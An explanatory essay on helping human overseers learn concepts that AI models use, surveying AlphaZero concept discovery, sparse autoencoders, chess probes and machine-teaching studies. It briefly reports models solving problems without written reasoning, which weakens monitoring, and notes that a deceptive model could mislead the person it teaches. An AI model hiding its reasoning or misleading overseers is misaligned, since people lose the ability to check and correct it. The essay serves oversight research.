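# Using AI tutors and interpretability tools to help people learn new concepts fast enough to oversee AI

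## Why people overseeing AI may need new concepts

Human oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) is the work people do to find out what an AI system is doing and to step in when it goes wrong. *Loss of Oversight* (Taylor, Heitmann et al., 2026), a report from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), divides this work into auditing models before release, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. Developers now commonly use one AI system to monitor another, but people still have to judge the findings. They can do this in their own terms only if they understand the concepts that the system's decisions depend on.

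Two kinds of tools might help people learn concepts they lack. Interpretability methods examine the internal workings of a trained model, and some of them identify concepts that the model uses. An AI tutor is a language model (an AI system that reads and writes text) set up to teach through explanation, questions and practice instead of just answering. Interpretability methods might find a concept that a model uses and people do not have, and an AI tutor might then teach it. It is an open question whether people can learn this way fast enough while AI keeps improving.

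### What a concept does for the person checking

A doctor looking at a chest scan may see a small lump with a spiky edge, and knows that a spiky edge is a reason to suspect cancer. Someone with no medical training sees only grey shapes in the same image. If an AI system recommends a biopsy because of the spiky edge, the doctor can check the edge and disagree, perhaps because an old infection left a scar there. The untrained person can only trust the system or refuse to. A sharper screen would not help them, because they lack the concept they need to judge the system's reason.

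A concept here is a reusable unit of knowledge that helps whoever has it to sort cases or solve a task. This definition follows *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023), a study of the chess program AlphaZero. In that paper, knowledge is information that someone can use for a task. For example, a person who understands what a beak is can use it to identify birds. A unit is minimal, meaning it contains no irrelevant detail. The paper's practical test is whether one agent can pass the concept to another and so help the other solve a task. By that test, someone who can recite the definition of a spiky edge but cannot find one on a new scan does not have the concept.

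Human-legible oversight means checking an AI system's reasoning or plans in terms that the checker understands. The explanation has to reflect the actual basis for the decision, and the checker has to be able to apply its concepts to the case at hand. Much useful oversight doesn't require this. A hospital can check a system that flags patients for cancer by counting how many of them turned out to have it. But this method needs past cases with known outcomes, which don't exist for a plan that nobody has tried. Checking the system's reasons is much more valuable in such cases, and it takes training. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists among its challenges that overseers may need new forms of expertise.

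Several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026). In the technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found some weakening faster than they had anticipated. For example, the Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing down any working, solved competition mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, where earlier models had managed only problems of about 6 minutes. When a model writes out less of its reasoning in ordinary words, the people checking it need to get more information elsewhere, and the model's internal concepts are one possible source.

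### Can the human vocabulary grow?

Schut and colleagues draw human and machine knowledge as two overlapping circles, H for what people know and M for what a machine "knows", meaning the internal representations that give rise to its abilities. The overlap is what both know, and H − M is what only people know. M − H contains machine-unique concepts, which the model represents and uses but people do not yet have.

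The stock example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played against the champion Lee Sedol in the second game of their 2016 match. The move surprised Lee and the commentators, and AlphaGo went on to win. AlphaGo may have based the move on a general pattern that human players had never recognized. In *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025) still counted that pattern among the things people had yet to understand.

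Much of the dispute about human-legible oversight is about whether people can expand their set of concepts. Suppose a system's decision depends on ten concepts, and people have eight of them. An explanation in existing human terms can convey those eight, but it omits the other two or replaces them with the nearest familiar word. If a later system uses twenty concepts for the same kind of decision and people still have only those eight, the share lost rises from one fifth to three fifths. So if human vocabulary is fixed, requiring a system to explain itself in that vocabulary loses more as the system learns more. If people can learn new concepts through teaching, they might learn four of the missing twelve, which would reduce the loss to two fifths. How much of the loss teaching recovers depends on how many of the new concepts people can learn and how quickly.

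Hewitt and colleagues want people to coin neologisms, new words for concepts that existing words do not capture. They consider the objection that people already have all the words they need, since people often extend their knowledge by combining familiar terms into a longer description. They grant that such a description may exist for any concept, but argue that it can be too long. Someone who had no word for "house" would have to describe one at every mention, and could not form "houseboat" or "courthouse". This concession weakens their claim more than they acknowledge, because it means that people could express these concepts without new words, though doing so would take too much time and attention. Still, a correct explanation as long as a book is of little use to a person who has to check a plan before it goes ahead.

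Hewitt and colleagues expect the gap between human and machine concepts to widen as machines pass human ability. Others expect larger models to close it, because the overlap grew quickly as language models went from barely coherent paragraphs to competent poetry and code within a few years. Hewitt and colleagues reply that the gap narrowed then because machines were still approaching human ability. That is plausible, but greater ability does not have to come from new concepts. According to Schut and colleagues, superhuman play can come from sheer computing power, from new ways of reasoning over existing knowledge, or from knowledge people do not yet have. People cannot learn a new concept from a program that wins only because it examines more positions. M − H may therefore grow more slowly than a model's scores.

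Human and AI concepts can also overlap less than they seem to. OpenAI researchers found a single unit in a network whose activity tracked the sentiment of a text reasonably well, and called it the "sentiment neuron". Hewitt and colleagues think the name is misleading, because the unit probably differs systematically from the human concept of sentiment in ways nobody has yet worked out. An overseer who sees a familiar word used with a slightly different meaning may approve a decision they have misunderstood. This is worse for oversight than an unknown term, which at least alerts them that they are missing something.

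Not everyone can learn every concept, either. Hewitt and colleagues and Schut and colleagues all borrow the psychologist Lev Vygotsky's idea of the zone of proximal development, which is the range of things a learner cannot yet do alone but can do with help. A learner will not grasp a concept outside that range, however good the lesson. With this in mind, Schut and colleagues chose four top grandmasters as learners and taught them new chess concepts extracted from AlphaZero. The grandmasters afterwards found more of the moves based on those concepts. This is evidence that people can learn at least some of what machines know and humans don't (M − H), though it comes from a game with centuries of shared human theory and from learners who were among the best in the world.

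### From Engelbart to microscope AI

People hoped to deliberately expand the human stock of concepts long before today's AI. In *Augmenting Human Intellect* (1962), the American engineer Douglas Engelbart listed four means by which a culture extends people's natural abilities: physical tools, language, methods and training. He counted as language both the concepts a person uses to divide up the world and the symbols for them. He observed that the mind learns in small steps, each depending on earlier ones, and a basic hypothesis of his was that people can design better structures of concepts and so become better at understanding complex problems. He offered little evidence for this. His experiment on how tools shape thought consisted of fastening a pencil to a brick, finding that writing became slower and less precise, and asking how a civilization with only such pencils would have developed.

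Engelbart also recorded the counter-argument that if people often need a concept and struggle to express it, their language will evolve to make it easier. But this happens among people who already use the concept. A concept unique to machines has no human users yet, so somebody has to introduce it to people first.

Carter and Nielsen (2017), in *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence*, proposed AI as a source of new tools for thought. They contrasted cognitive outsourcing, in which a machine solves a person's problem, with cognitive transformation, in which the person learns to think with new operations. Their main example was a tool for designing fonts. A neural network trained on more than 50,000 fonts learned to describe each 4,096-pixel letter image with 40 numbers. To find a direction for "bolder", Carter and Nielsen averaged those numbers over a set of bold fonts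 and subtracted the average for a set of non-bold fonts. Moving a new font along that direction thickened the lines and also lowered the crossbar of a capital A, which kept the enclosed space open, as expert designers do to keep letters legible. Nobody had programmed that rule, but a designer who used the tool could come to notice and adopt it.

Carter and Nielsen acknowledged that the rule stayed implicit in the model and the user had to spot it. They also acknowledged that models absorb errors. In some face models, the direction for "more smiling" also made faces look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs. They also warned that a good new concept can look strange at first. In 1948, physicists readily accepted Julian Schwinger's conventional algebra but were baffled by Richard Feynman's diagrams, which later proved more powerful. A trial that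 judges a concept by how clear learners find it right after the lesson could therefore reject a good one.

*Chris Olah's views on AGI safety* (2019), a post by Evan Hubinger, connects tools for thought to AI safety. Olah, who led an interpretability team at OpenAI at the time, confirmed in the comments that the account was pretty accurate. He credited Carter and Nielsen as a deep influence and his colleague Nick Cammarata with the term "microscope AI", which means learning from a model by inspecting it instead of letting it act. People would train a model to predict some body of data, look inside to see what it had learned, and use that insight to make their own decisions. With Google Translate, for instance, the goal would be to learn what the system had learned about languages, rather than to get translations. Olah thought microscopes were unlikely to compete with AI systems that act for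 themselves, and he put most of his hopes in other uses of interpretability.

The same post contains a conjecture about how interpretability changes as models improve. Very simple models are easy to interpret. Somewhat stronger ones are messy because they lack the capacity to express the concepts they need and fall back on confused substitutes. Still stronger models have crisper concepts, and Olah expected this trend to continue up to about human level. Beyond that, he expected the concepts to stay crisp but become alien to people. He had evidence only for the improvement below human level, having found the image classifier InceptionV1 easier to interpret than the older AlexNet. The decline beyond human level was a guess. In the comments, Olah described the alien concepts as abstractions that are extremely useful to anyone who can internalize them but "take more and more effort to understand".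 That description fits the case for teaching, because on that reading overseers could still learn the concepts of very capable models, though each one would take them more time.

Daniel Filan, reviewing the post later, was less convinced because he knew of no new Go knowledge that anyone had gained by looking inside Go programs, although strong ones had been public for a couple of years. Players had instead changed their openings by watching the programs' moves and estimated winning chances. He also argued that a concept can be easy to understand but hard to recover, since neuroscientists cannot identify ordinary human concepts from the wiring of a brain. The 2023 chess study with the grandmasters partly answers his first point, because its concepts came from inside the program, but his second point still applies to far larger systems.

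More recently, Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) argued in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* that models should help teach people how to understand them. A model would talk with a person, keep track of what they know and have misunderstood, and adapt its explanations accordingly. They wanted people to start while models are still largely cooperative. A deceptive model could mislead the person it is teaching, and they thought direct inspection might be better for high-stakes uses, which limits the approach for oversight because the stakes there are often high.

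### Measuring whether someone has learned

A person can enjoy a lesson and feel enlightened without learning anything. The British AI pioneer Donald Michie set a stricter standard in a classification of machine learning that *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) revives. A weak learner improves its own predictions from data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in explicit symbols. An ultra-strong learner teaches what it has learned to a person, whose performance then measurably exceeds what they could reach by studying the data alone. Testing for ultra-strong learning requires a comparison with people who study the data alone, since people also improve through practice.

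Researchers can test whether an AI tutor helps people learn by running a randomized trial. Suppose they toss a coin for each of 200 trainee doctors, giving about half of them an AI tutor for reading scans and the rest the same hours with a textbook. Because chance decides who gets the tutor, the groups should be alike on average in talent and motivation, so the researchers can attribute a clear difference in later scores to the tutor. If the doctors had chosen for themselves, the most motivated might all have picked the tutor.

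Researchers usually report the result in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how widely individual scores spread around their average. They divide the difference between the two groups' average scores by the SD. If the tutored group averages 66 marks out of 100, the textbook group averages 62, and the SD is 16 marks, the effect is (66 − 62) / 16 = 0.25 SD. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical tutored doctor would then score higher than about 60% of the textbook group, compared with 50% if the tutor had made no difference. Dividing by the SD lets readers compare trials that used different tests, but the comparison can mislead because the SD depends on who takes part. Among specialists whose scores have an SD of only 8 marks, the same 4-mark gain would count as 0.5 SD.

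Whether the test allows AI help matters as much as the arithmetic. If the doctors use the AI during the exam, their marks reflect its abilities as well as their own, so measuring what they have learned takes an unaided test, meaning one without AI help. This distinction matters more in oversight than in most work, because someone who can judge a system's reasons only with that system's help adds little independent judgment.

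Teachers often use prototypes, examples that show a concept strongly, and a learner can pass a test on similar examples by remembering what the prototypes looked like. A test of transfer checks whether the learner can use the concept correctly on cases unlike those in the lesson, such as scans from another hospital's machine, or spiky edges so faint that the lesson would have left them out. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* sets an even higher standard for research, that scientists taught by an AI should be able to solve problems or design experiments they couldn't before.

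Conversational teaching makes experiments harder to run. Each learner asks different questions and so gets a different lesson, and Kim and colleagues warn that this makes controlled comparisons and reproducible results very difficult. A trial can still randomly assign people to have the tutor or not. This estimates the average effect of having the tutor, but researchers need a further experiment to find out which explanation produced that effect.

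## Finding concepts in a model that people do not have

To find out whether a model uses a familiar concept, researchers can collect labelled examples of it and look for a matching pattern in the model's internals. This works well in chess. The 2022 study *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human concepts in AlphaZero's network, although the program had learned by playing against itself, without human games. People can't label examples of a concept they don't have, so a search for concepts that only the model has must work without labels. It must also separate new concepts from known ones and from noise.

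Schut, Tomašev and colleagues describe a complete procedure for finding concepts that people do not have in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (2025), the journal version of their 2023 chess study. They extract many candidate concepts from AlphaZero, then discard any that another program cannot learn or that human games already seem to contain.

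### Extracting a candidate from AlphaZero's choices

AlphaZero combines a neural network with Monte Carlo tree search. The network estimates how promising each move in a chess position is and who is likely to win. The search uses these estimates to explore possible sequences of moves and choose among them. Each layer of the network represents the position as a list of numbers, called activations. Layer 19 has 16,384 activations, so it represents each position as a point in a 16,384-dimensional space.

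Schut and colleagues assume that a concept corresponds to a direction in that space, which they write as a concept vector v. They score a position on the concept by taking the inner product v·z, where z is the vector of activations. This means multiplying each activation by the matching entry of v and adding up the products.

They concentrated on positions likely to need advanced ideas. They took two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 points stronger than the other on the Elo scale used to rate chess players, and kept the positions where the two preferred different moves. In each position the search chose one line of play and rejected others. If it had a reason for the choice, the chosen line should contain more of something than a rejected line does. The method looks for the simplest vector that scores the chosen line at least as high after every move:

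minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·zₜ⁺ ≥ v·zₜ⁻ for every depth t up to T

Here zₜ⁺ stands for the activations after t moves of the chosen line, and zₜ⁻ for those after t moves of a rejected line. The L1 norm, ‖v‖₁, is the sum of the absolute values of v's entries. Minimising it drives most entries to exactly zero, so the vector depends on only a few activations. The method uses this sparsity to meet its requirement that a concept contain no irrelevant detail.

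Schut and colleagues reverse the inequality for plans that work by preventing something, such as the loss of a piece. They drop pairs of lines that the search rated about equally, since the choice between them may have been arbitrary. They also add rejected lines that branch off one or more moves later. The extra comparisons make it less likely that one vector mixes several concepts.

Suppose a layer has only two activations. After one move, the chosen line gives (3, 1) and the rejected line gives (1, 2). After two moves, they give (4, 3) and (2, 2). The vector (1, 1) scores the chosen line higher both times, 4 to 3 and then 7 to 4, and its L1 norm is 2. The vector (0.5, 0) also scores it higher both times, 1.5 to 0.5 and then 2 to 1, and its norm is 0.5. The method selects (0.5, 0) over (1, 1) because its norm is smaller, which shows that the first activation is enough to tell the two lines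 apart. The vector (0, 1) fails because, after one move, it scores the chosen line 1 and the rejected line 2.

As printed, however, the problem has a useless solution, (0, 0). This vector gives every line a score of 0, which satisfies every constraint, and no vector has a smaller norm. The usual remedy is to add a margin, for instance by requiring the chosen line to score at least 1 higher. With that margin, the best solution in the example is (0.5, 0). The size of the margin doesn't affect the direction of v as long as it is the same for every comparison, because doubling the margin simply doubles v.

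It isn't clear which remedy Schut and colleagues used. In the 2023 version, they mention only a standard solver in cvxpy, a Python library for such problems, and they give no margin there or in the main text of the journal article. One of their later formulas divides by the vector's norm, which is impossible for a zero vector, so they must have excluded it somehow. Outsiders can't check, because AlphaZero's code is proprietary.

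A bigger problem is that the constraints are easy to meet. One position supplies far fewer comparisons than the 16,384 dimensions of layer 19, so some non-zero vector will nearly always satisfy them all, even if there was no good reason for the search's choice. Schut and colleagues accept that many candidates apply to only one position or represent something people already know. A candidate vector is therefore very weak evidence of a concept until it has passed the filters.

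### Can another program learn it?

The teachability filter starts by finding prototypes, which are other positions where the chosen and rejected lines satisfy the same constraints for the same vector. In one prototype, White's queen and rooks are ready to attack a weakened Black king, and most players would continue by capturing on h5 with a rook. AlphaZero instead moves its queen to c1 to regroup on the other side of the board, the only plan that keeps White's advantage. Schut and colleagues describe the concept roughly as piece manoeuvres that span the board, but warn that such labels oversimplify.

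Next they need a student that understands chess but lacks the concept. They use the latest saved copy of AlphaZero from its training that agrees with the finished program on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes. They train this student to match the finished program's move probabilities on some of the prototypes, then test it on others. After 50 passes through a small set of prototypes, a student played such positions as well as AlphaZero had after 10,000 to 250,000 more rounds of ordinary training.

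This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates, which Schut and colleagues attribute to the rule for choosing the student. Most candidates probably failed because no suitable student lacked them, rather than because they were unteachable. The article includes no separate count of concepts that a student tried to learn and could not.

Schut and colleagues compared these students with others trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. The students trained on prototypes did better on new prototypes, as expected if they had learned the concept, but they also did better on random positions. So the prototypes may have been better training material in general, perhaps because they came from harder positions. Schut and colleagues say that a random vector would produce no improvement, but they plot a comparison with random positions instead. Training another group on equally hard positions that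 share no concept vector would show how much of the gain came from the concept.

The student is also an odd substitute for a person. It has the same architecture as its teacher and has had part of the same training, so it may easily learn a concept that no person could learn from the same examples. The filter also discards concepts that take long study, even though AlphaZero's decisions may depend on some of them.

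### Is it new to people?

Schut and colleagues use grandmasters' games as a proxy for human knowledge. To decide which layers to search, they ran positions from those games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network, stacked the activations for each set into a matrix, and compared the ranks of the two matrices. A matrix's rank is the number of independent directions in which its rows vary. At layer 19 the rank was 8,269 for AlphaZero's games and 7,857 for human games, a difference of about 5%. At layer 23 the gap was smaller (6,771 against 6,544). For the raw input positions, the rank was slightly lower for AlphaZero's games than for human games (728 against 730). Schut and colleagues take this to mean that the gap in later layers does not come merely from AlphaZero's games having more varied positions.

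The comparison is a reasonable guide to where to look, because activations at layer 19 vary in more ways on AlphaZero's games than on human games. It does not show that AlphaZero has 412 concepts that people lack. A direction may not be a concept, and comparing two counts does not measure how far the two sets of directions overlap, so human games could also contain directions that are missing from AlphaZero's. More importantly, both sets of games pass through AlphaZero's network, so the rank for human games measures how that network responds to grandmasters' moves, not what grandmasters know. The record of a game omits ideas that a player considered and rejected. The published table also gives no margin of error, so some of the gap could be chance.

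The novelty filter applies the same idea to each concept vector. Schut and colleagues compute one set of basis vectors from human games and another from AlphaZero's games. They rebuild the concept vector as closely as they can by adding scaled basis vectors from the human set, then do the same with an equal number from AlphaZero's set. A concept passes if AlphaZero's set gives a smaller error at every number of vectors they try. Suppose the concept vector is (3, 4), the human basis is the single vector (1, 0), and AlphaZero's is (0, 1). The best human reconstruction is (3, 0), with a squared error of 16, and AlphaZero's is (0, 4), with a squared error of 9. The concept scores 16 − 9 = 7 and passes.

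This filter removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts. About 24 of every 1,000 candidates survived the teachability stage, and 17 or 18 survived both stages.

The test only compares how well the two bases rebuild a concept. In the example, AlphaZero's basis also rebuilds the concept badly, and the concept passes only because the human basis does worse. A concept that appears in chess books but rarely in grandmasters' games could pass as well. Schut and colleagues admit that novelty in chess is partly subjective, and they describe the surviving concepts as often combining familiar principles in situations where human players would not apply them. These concepts are new in a weaker sense than one nobody could have described. A person checking a plan could still miss them, because someone can know every principle involved without knowing when to combine them.

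### Sparse autoencoders

The chess method needs a search that ranks alternative lines of play, which many models don't have. Sparse autoencoders need only a model's activations, so researchers can apply them to models of language, images or biology. Sparse autoencoders are based on the superposition hypothesis, which says that a network can represent many more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction and using only a few at a time.

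A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that rewrites each set of activations as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. Suppose the dictionary contains (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the activations are (2, 2). Training pushes the autoencoder to use twice (1, 1) rather than twice (1, 0) plus twice (0, 1), because that takes one direction instead of two. Researchers call each direction in the dictionary a feature. Nobody specifies beforehand what a feature should mean, so researchers look at the inputs that activate it most strongly and try to work out what those inputs have in common.

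This makes sparse autoencoders a natural tool for finding unknown concepts, and Peng, Movva and colleagues recommended them for this in their 2025 paper, *Use sparse autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, not to act on known concepts*. However, unknown concepts are hard to recognize. In *Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents*, Poupart (2024) combined the technique with Schut and colleagues' contrast between chosen and rejected lines, and applied it to Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program modelled on AlphaZero. The features he chose to interpret seemed to represent familiar concepts, such as the safety of pieces and threats by a rook. A simple classifier that used the features to tell chosen lines from rejected ones had an F1 score of only 0.54 to 0.58, where 1 is perfect, so the features captured little of what separates a good plan from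 a worse one.

Biology is a more promising place to look, because biologists know their concepts are incomplete. *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic* (Kendiukhov, 2026) trained autoencoders on every layer of Geneformer and scGPT, two models of gene activity in single cells. For each feature, it checked whether the 20 genes that activated the feature most overlapped with known groups of genes in five databases. Depending on the layer, 29% to 59% of the features matched at least one known group.

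The features that matched nothing could be undiscovered biology, noise, or combinations that no database lists. The study calls 99.8% of Geneformer's features "novel" only because they do not line up with the main directions that an older statistical method finds in the same activations. More than half of them matched known biology. The total of 82,525 features mostly reflects the dictionary size Kendiukhov chose, because he gave each of Geneformer's 18 layers 4,608 entries and nearly all of them came into use. The total therefore does not support his suggestion that the model has that many concepts.

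Kendiukhov also tested whether the features capture how genes control one another. He used experiments that had suppressed individual transcription factors (proteins that switch other genes on or off) and checked whether the features responded specifically to each factor's known targets. They did for only 3 of 48 factors. The features seem to reflect which genes tend to be active together much more than which gene controls which. Someone who learned such a feature as a concept might sort cells correctly but would probably predict a drug's effect poorly.

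*Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* (January 2026), from the interpretability company Goodfire, came closer to a discovery. Goodfire studied how Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model trained on human DNA, detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA fragments in blood. The company found that nine features accounted for most of the model's success, and all nine tracked fragment length. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation (chemical marks on DNA) but not to fragment length.

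Goodfire then checked whether the finding was useful without the model by building a simple statistical classifier from fragment lengths alone and testing it on 25 people from a separate study. Its AUROC, the chance that it ranks a random patient above a random healthy person, was 0.78, where 0.5 is guesswork. A similar classifier based on methylation scored 0.55. With so few people, the 95% confidence intervals were very wide (0.56 to 0.95 for fragment length and 0.29 to 0.79 for methylation), so the advantage is uncertain. Goodfire also warns that fragment length may reflect data collection methods rather than the disease.

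If the result holds up, people will have learned of a new connection between fragment length and Alzheimer's from a model's internals. Fragment length was already a familiar concept that biologists measured and cancer researchers used to detect disease. Researchers could read the features because they matched a quantity that people could already name. Schut and colleagues count new connections between existing concepts as machine-unique knowledge, so this one qualifies under their broad definition. The case leaves open whether researchers could recognize a feature that matched nothing they knew.

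The standard ways of evaluating features help little with this. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) studied autoencoders for image models. For one of their measures, a language model proposes an explanation of a feature from descriptions of image patches and the strength of the feature's response to each. A language model then uses that explanation to predict the feature's response to other images, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual responses. They found that this score did not correlate with the usual technical measures, such as how few features the autoencoder uses at a time, and that those measures did not correlate with one another.

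Explanation scores of this kind also make new concepts easy to miss. A feature scores well if a language model can describe it in existing words. A feature for a concept with no name and no short description would score badly, as would a meaningless feature, so researchers who keep only high-scoring features would discard both.

### Does a concept have to be a direction?

The chess method and sparse autoencoders both assume that a concept is a direction in a model's activations. Many concepts fit this assumption well enough for researchers to detect them, but according to Chiaburu and colleagues, several studies have found concepts that take up more than one dimension or that no straight boundary can separate. In the Alzheimer's project, for example, fragment length lay along a U-shaped curve in Pleiades's activations. Biologists treat it as a single quantity, but the autoencoder split it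 among nine features. If the researchers had not already known about fragment length, they might have mistaken these for nine separate discoveries.

Schut and colleagues concede that their method may miss nonlinear concepts, but say it still finds useful ones. That is a fair defence for teaching chess but a weaker one for oversight, because a dangerous decision may depend on a concept the method misses.

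Results can also depend on the data. Schut and colleagues note that methods relying on labelled examples can give inconsistent results when the examples change. Sparse autoencoders do not need labels, but Paulo and Belrose reported in 2025 that they learn different features even when trained on the same data. A larger or more varied dataset may not help much. When Kendiukhov added cells from several tissues to his autoencoder's training data, the number of transcription factors with specific responses rose only from 3 to 5 of 48, which suggests that the limit lay in the model itself.

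In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (NeurIPS 2025), Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues tested how well human concepts can be detected at different depths of a chess model. The model has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster level without search. They chose six strategic concepts, including control of the centre and knight outposts (knights deep in enemy territory, protected by pawns), and trained probes, which are simple classifiers, to detect each concept from the model's activations. One probe was adapted from Schut and colleagues' concept vectors. In the early layers, probes detected the concepts with up to 85% accuracy. By layer 15 of 18, accuracy was typically 50–65%, where guessing would give 50%.

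Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the model's later layers, which drive its strong play, drift towards "alien" representations. This resembles Olah's conjecture about models beyond human level, although it compares layers of one model instead of models of different ability. But human concepts may be hard to detect in the later layers for more ordinary reasons. Layers near the output need only enough information to judge a move, so the network may discard a concept once it has used it. Two of the three probes also read the activations at only one place in the input, where the candidate move appears, and the concept could be present elsewhere. The third probe read all the places and did worst of all, but it was a very small network, so its failure does not show that the concepts are absent. Weak detection of human concepts in a layer is a reason to search it for new ones, but it is not evidence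 that the layer contains any.

Lomasov and colleagues also used Chess960, a variant that shuffles the starting pieces and so makes memorized openings useless. Experts labelled 240 positions from such games, 40 for each concept. When the researchers trained probes on standard chess and tested them on these positions, accuracy for knight outposts fell from 84% to 72% with concept vectors. They describe the overall drop as 10–20% and infer that the model relies on memorized patterns, but their table shows drops of 1 to 12 percentage points, with control of the centre barely affected on one probe. Probes trained only on Chess960 often did even worse. The researchers take this as a sign that such positions are harder for the model, but having only 240 positions to learn from could equally explain it.

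In AlphaZero, by contrast, human concepts were still easy to detect in a late layer, even though the system is superhuman. When Schut and colleagues validated their method on known concepts in the 2023 version of their paper, the constraints for concepts from the Strategic Test Suite held 92% of the time at layer 19, the last layer of the network's main body. Lomasov and colleagues took their standard examples from the same suite, but the two studies' percentages are not directly comparable because the networks and tests differ. Layer 19 was also one of the two layers that Schut and colleagues then searched for new concepts, and it yielded some that AlphaZero's developers judged to be new.

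## Turning a model's concept into a lesson

Somebody has to turn a concept vector into teaching material before a person can learn from it. A vector from AlphaZero's layer 19, for example, is a list of 16,384 numbers, and a grandmaster who read all of them would learn nothing about chess.

Prototypes are the simplest choice. They need no words, so they suit a concept that nobody can describe yet, but the learner has to work out which of their many shared features matters. A contrasting pair, two cases that differ only in the concept, makes the relevant feature easier to identify, but someone has to find or generate the pair. A new word doesn't explain the concept, but it lets people refer to it while they are still learning it. A verbal definition is quick to read and easy to pass on, though it may replace an unfamiliar concept with the nearest familiar one. A dialogue can use all of these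 and adapt them to the learner.

### How few examples can fix a concept

Machine teaching is the study of how to choose examples for a learner when the teacher already knows the answer. Zhu, Singla and colleagues (2018), in *An Overview of Machine Teaching*, introduce it with the example of a single boundary. Suppose every case has a score between 0 and 1, and cases scoring 0.3 or more belong to the concept. The learner knows there is a boundary but not where it lies. Ten random examples might include a non-member at 0.21 and a member at 0.37, with nothing in between, so the boundary could be anywhere in that gap. The size of the gap is roughly inversely proportional to the number of examples, so locating the boundary to within 0.001 takes about 1,000 examples. A learner who can ask about any score can halve the gap with each question and needs about 10 questions, since 2¹⁰ is 1,024. A teacher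 who knows the boundary needs two examples, a non-member at 0.2995 and a member at 0.3005.

The teaching dimension of a concept is the smallest number of examples needed to rule out every alternative the learner is considering. It can be small even when the concept looks complicated. Zhu and colleagues show that a support vector machine can learn a flat boundary in any number of dimensions from two well-chosen examples. This kind of program places its boundary as far as possible from the nearest examples on each side. A concept vector with a cut-off score defines a flat boundary, so two sets of activations could in principle teach the concept to the program. A person would see only two chess positions that differ in many ways, and couldn't tell which difference mattered. Real positions with the required activations may not even exist.

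The two-example lesson also depends on knowing how the learner generalizes. In another of Zhu and colleagues' cases, the learner estimates the slope of a line through zero but always shrinks its estimate. If the true slope is 2, an accurate example is x = 1, y = 2. From this example, a learner with a shrinkage weight of 1 estimates the slope as 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. To teach this learner the correct slope with one example at x = 1, the teacher has to show y = 4, which is false. Zhu and colleagues note that lying to human students in this way may raise ethical questions.

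Psychologists have built similar reasoning into Bayesian models of how people teach one another. Shafto, Goodman and Griffiths proposed in 2014 that a helpful teacher chooses the examples that most increase the learner's belief in the right concept, as described in *What Makes a Good Example?* (Qiu, Leong and LaTourrette, 2026). These examples need not reflect how common each kind of case is. A learner who knows the teacher is helping can also draw conclusions from what the teacher left out. *Pedagogical learning* (2017) proposed building machine learners that do the same with examples from people.

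For instance, a trainee doctor might think it equally likely that a warning sign covers only spiky lumps or both spiky and lobed ones. A teacher who means the narrow concept can show only spiky lumps. Suppose a teacher who means the broad concept picks examples in proportion to how strongly each supports it. That support is 0.5 for a spiky lump, which fits both concepts, and 1 for a lobed lump, which fits only the broad one. This teacher shows a spiky lump a third of the time, so a trainee who sees one should put the probability of the narrow concept at 1 / (1 + 1/3), or 75%, instead of 50%.

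That conclusion is justified only if the teacher chose examples this way. A program that selects prototypes by their scores on a concept vector doesn't account for the alternatives a learner might have in mind. Learners who assume it does may settle on too narrow a concept, so a lesson should include an explanation of how the program chose its examples.

### Choosing examples for people

People learn poorly from examples right beside the boundary between two categories, though such examples suit a learner with perfect recall. In *Optimal Teaching for Limited-Capacity Human Learners* (Patil, Zhu and colleagues, 2014), 600 online participants learned to sort horizontal lines into two overlapping categories by length. Each participant studied 20 lines and then sorted 60 without feedback. The researchers had chosen some of the training sets to suit a model that, like people, relies on a few remembered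 examples to make a decision. This model's expected error was 24.5% after training on lines clumped far from the boundary and 39.7% when the lines were clumped beside it. A model with much better recall had an error of 21.6% with either set, the lowest possible given the overlap. People did best with the lines far from the boundary, as the limited model predicted.

A reviewer for NIPS, the conference that published the paper, objected that beating one random set did not show that clear-cut examples are the best strategy for people. The random set was also at a disadvantage because its feedback sometimes contradicted the boundary rule, while feedback in the chosen sets never did. The comparison between near and far examples doesn't have this problem. Still, an overseer will meet borderline cases, and clear examples alone give no practice with them. One remedy is to start with extreme examples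 and move towards the boundary. *Crowdsourcing the Perception of Machine Teaching* (2020) describes research finding that many untrained people teach this way.

Explanations can help too. Mac Aodha, Su and colleagues (2018), in *Teaching Categories to Human Learners with Visual Explanations*, taught online workers to identify butterflies, eye diseases and handwritten Chinese characters. Their algorithm, EXPLAIN, simulated a learner who switches between possible rules after mistakes, and chose images to steer that learner towards the right one. It favoured images that were typical of their class and had clear explanations. The explanations were highlighted regions that had contributed most to an image classifier's decision, so this was an early use of interpretability results as teaching material. Each worker saw 20 teaching images and then classified 20 test images without feedback. About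 40 people took each version of each lesson, with the following average test scores:

| Lesson | Random images | Random images, highlighted | Chosen images | Chosen images, highlighted (EXPLAIN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Butterflies (5 species) | 65% | 67% | 65% | 68% |
| Eye scans (3 classes) | 51% | 63% | 65% | 72% |
| Chinese characters (3) | 47% | 59% | 52% | 46% |
| Chinese characters, using human similarity judgments | – | – | 53% | 65% |

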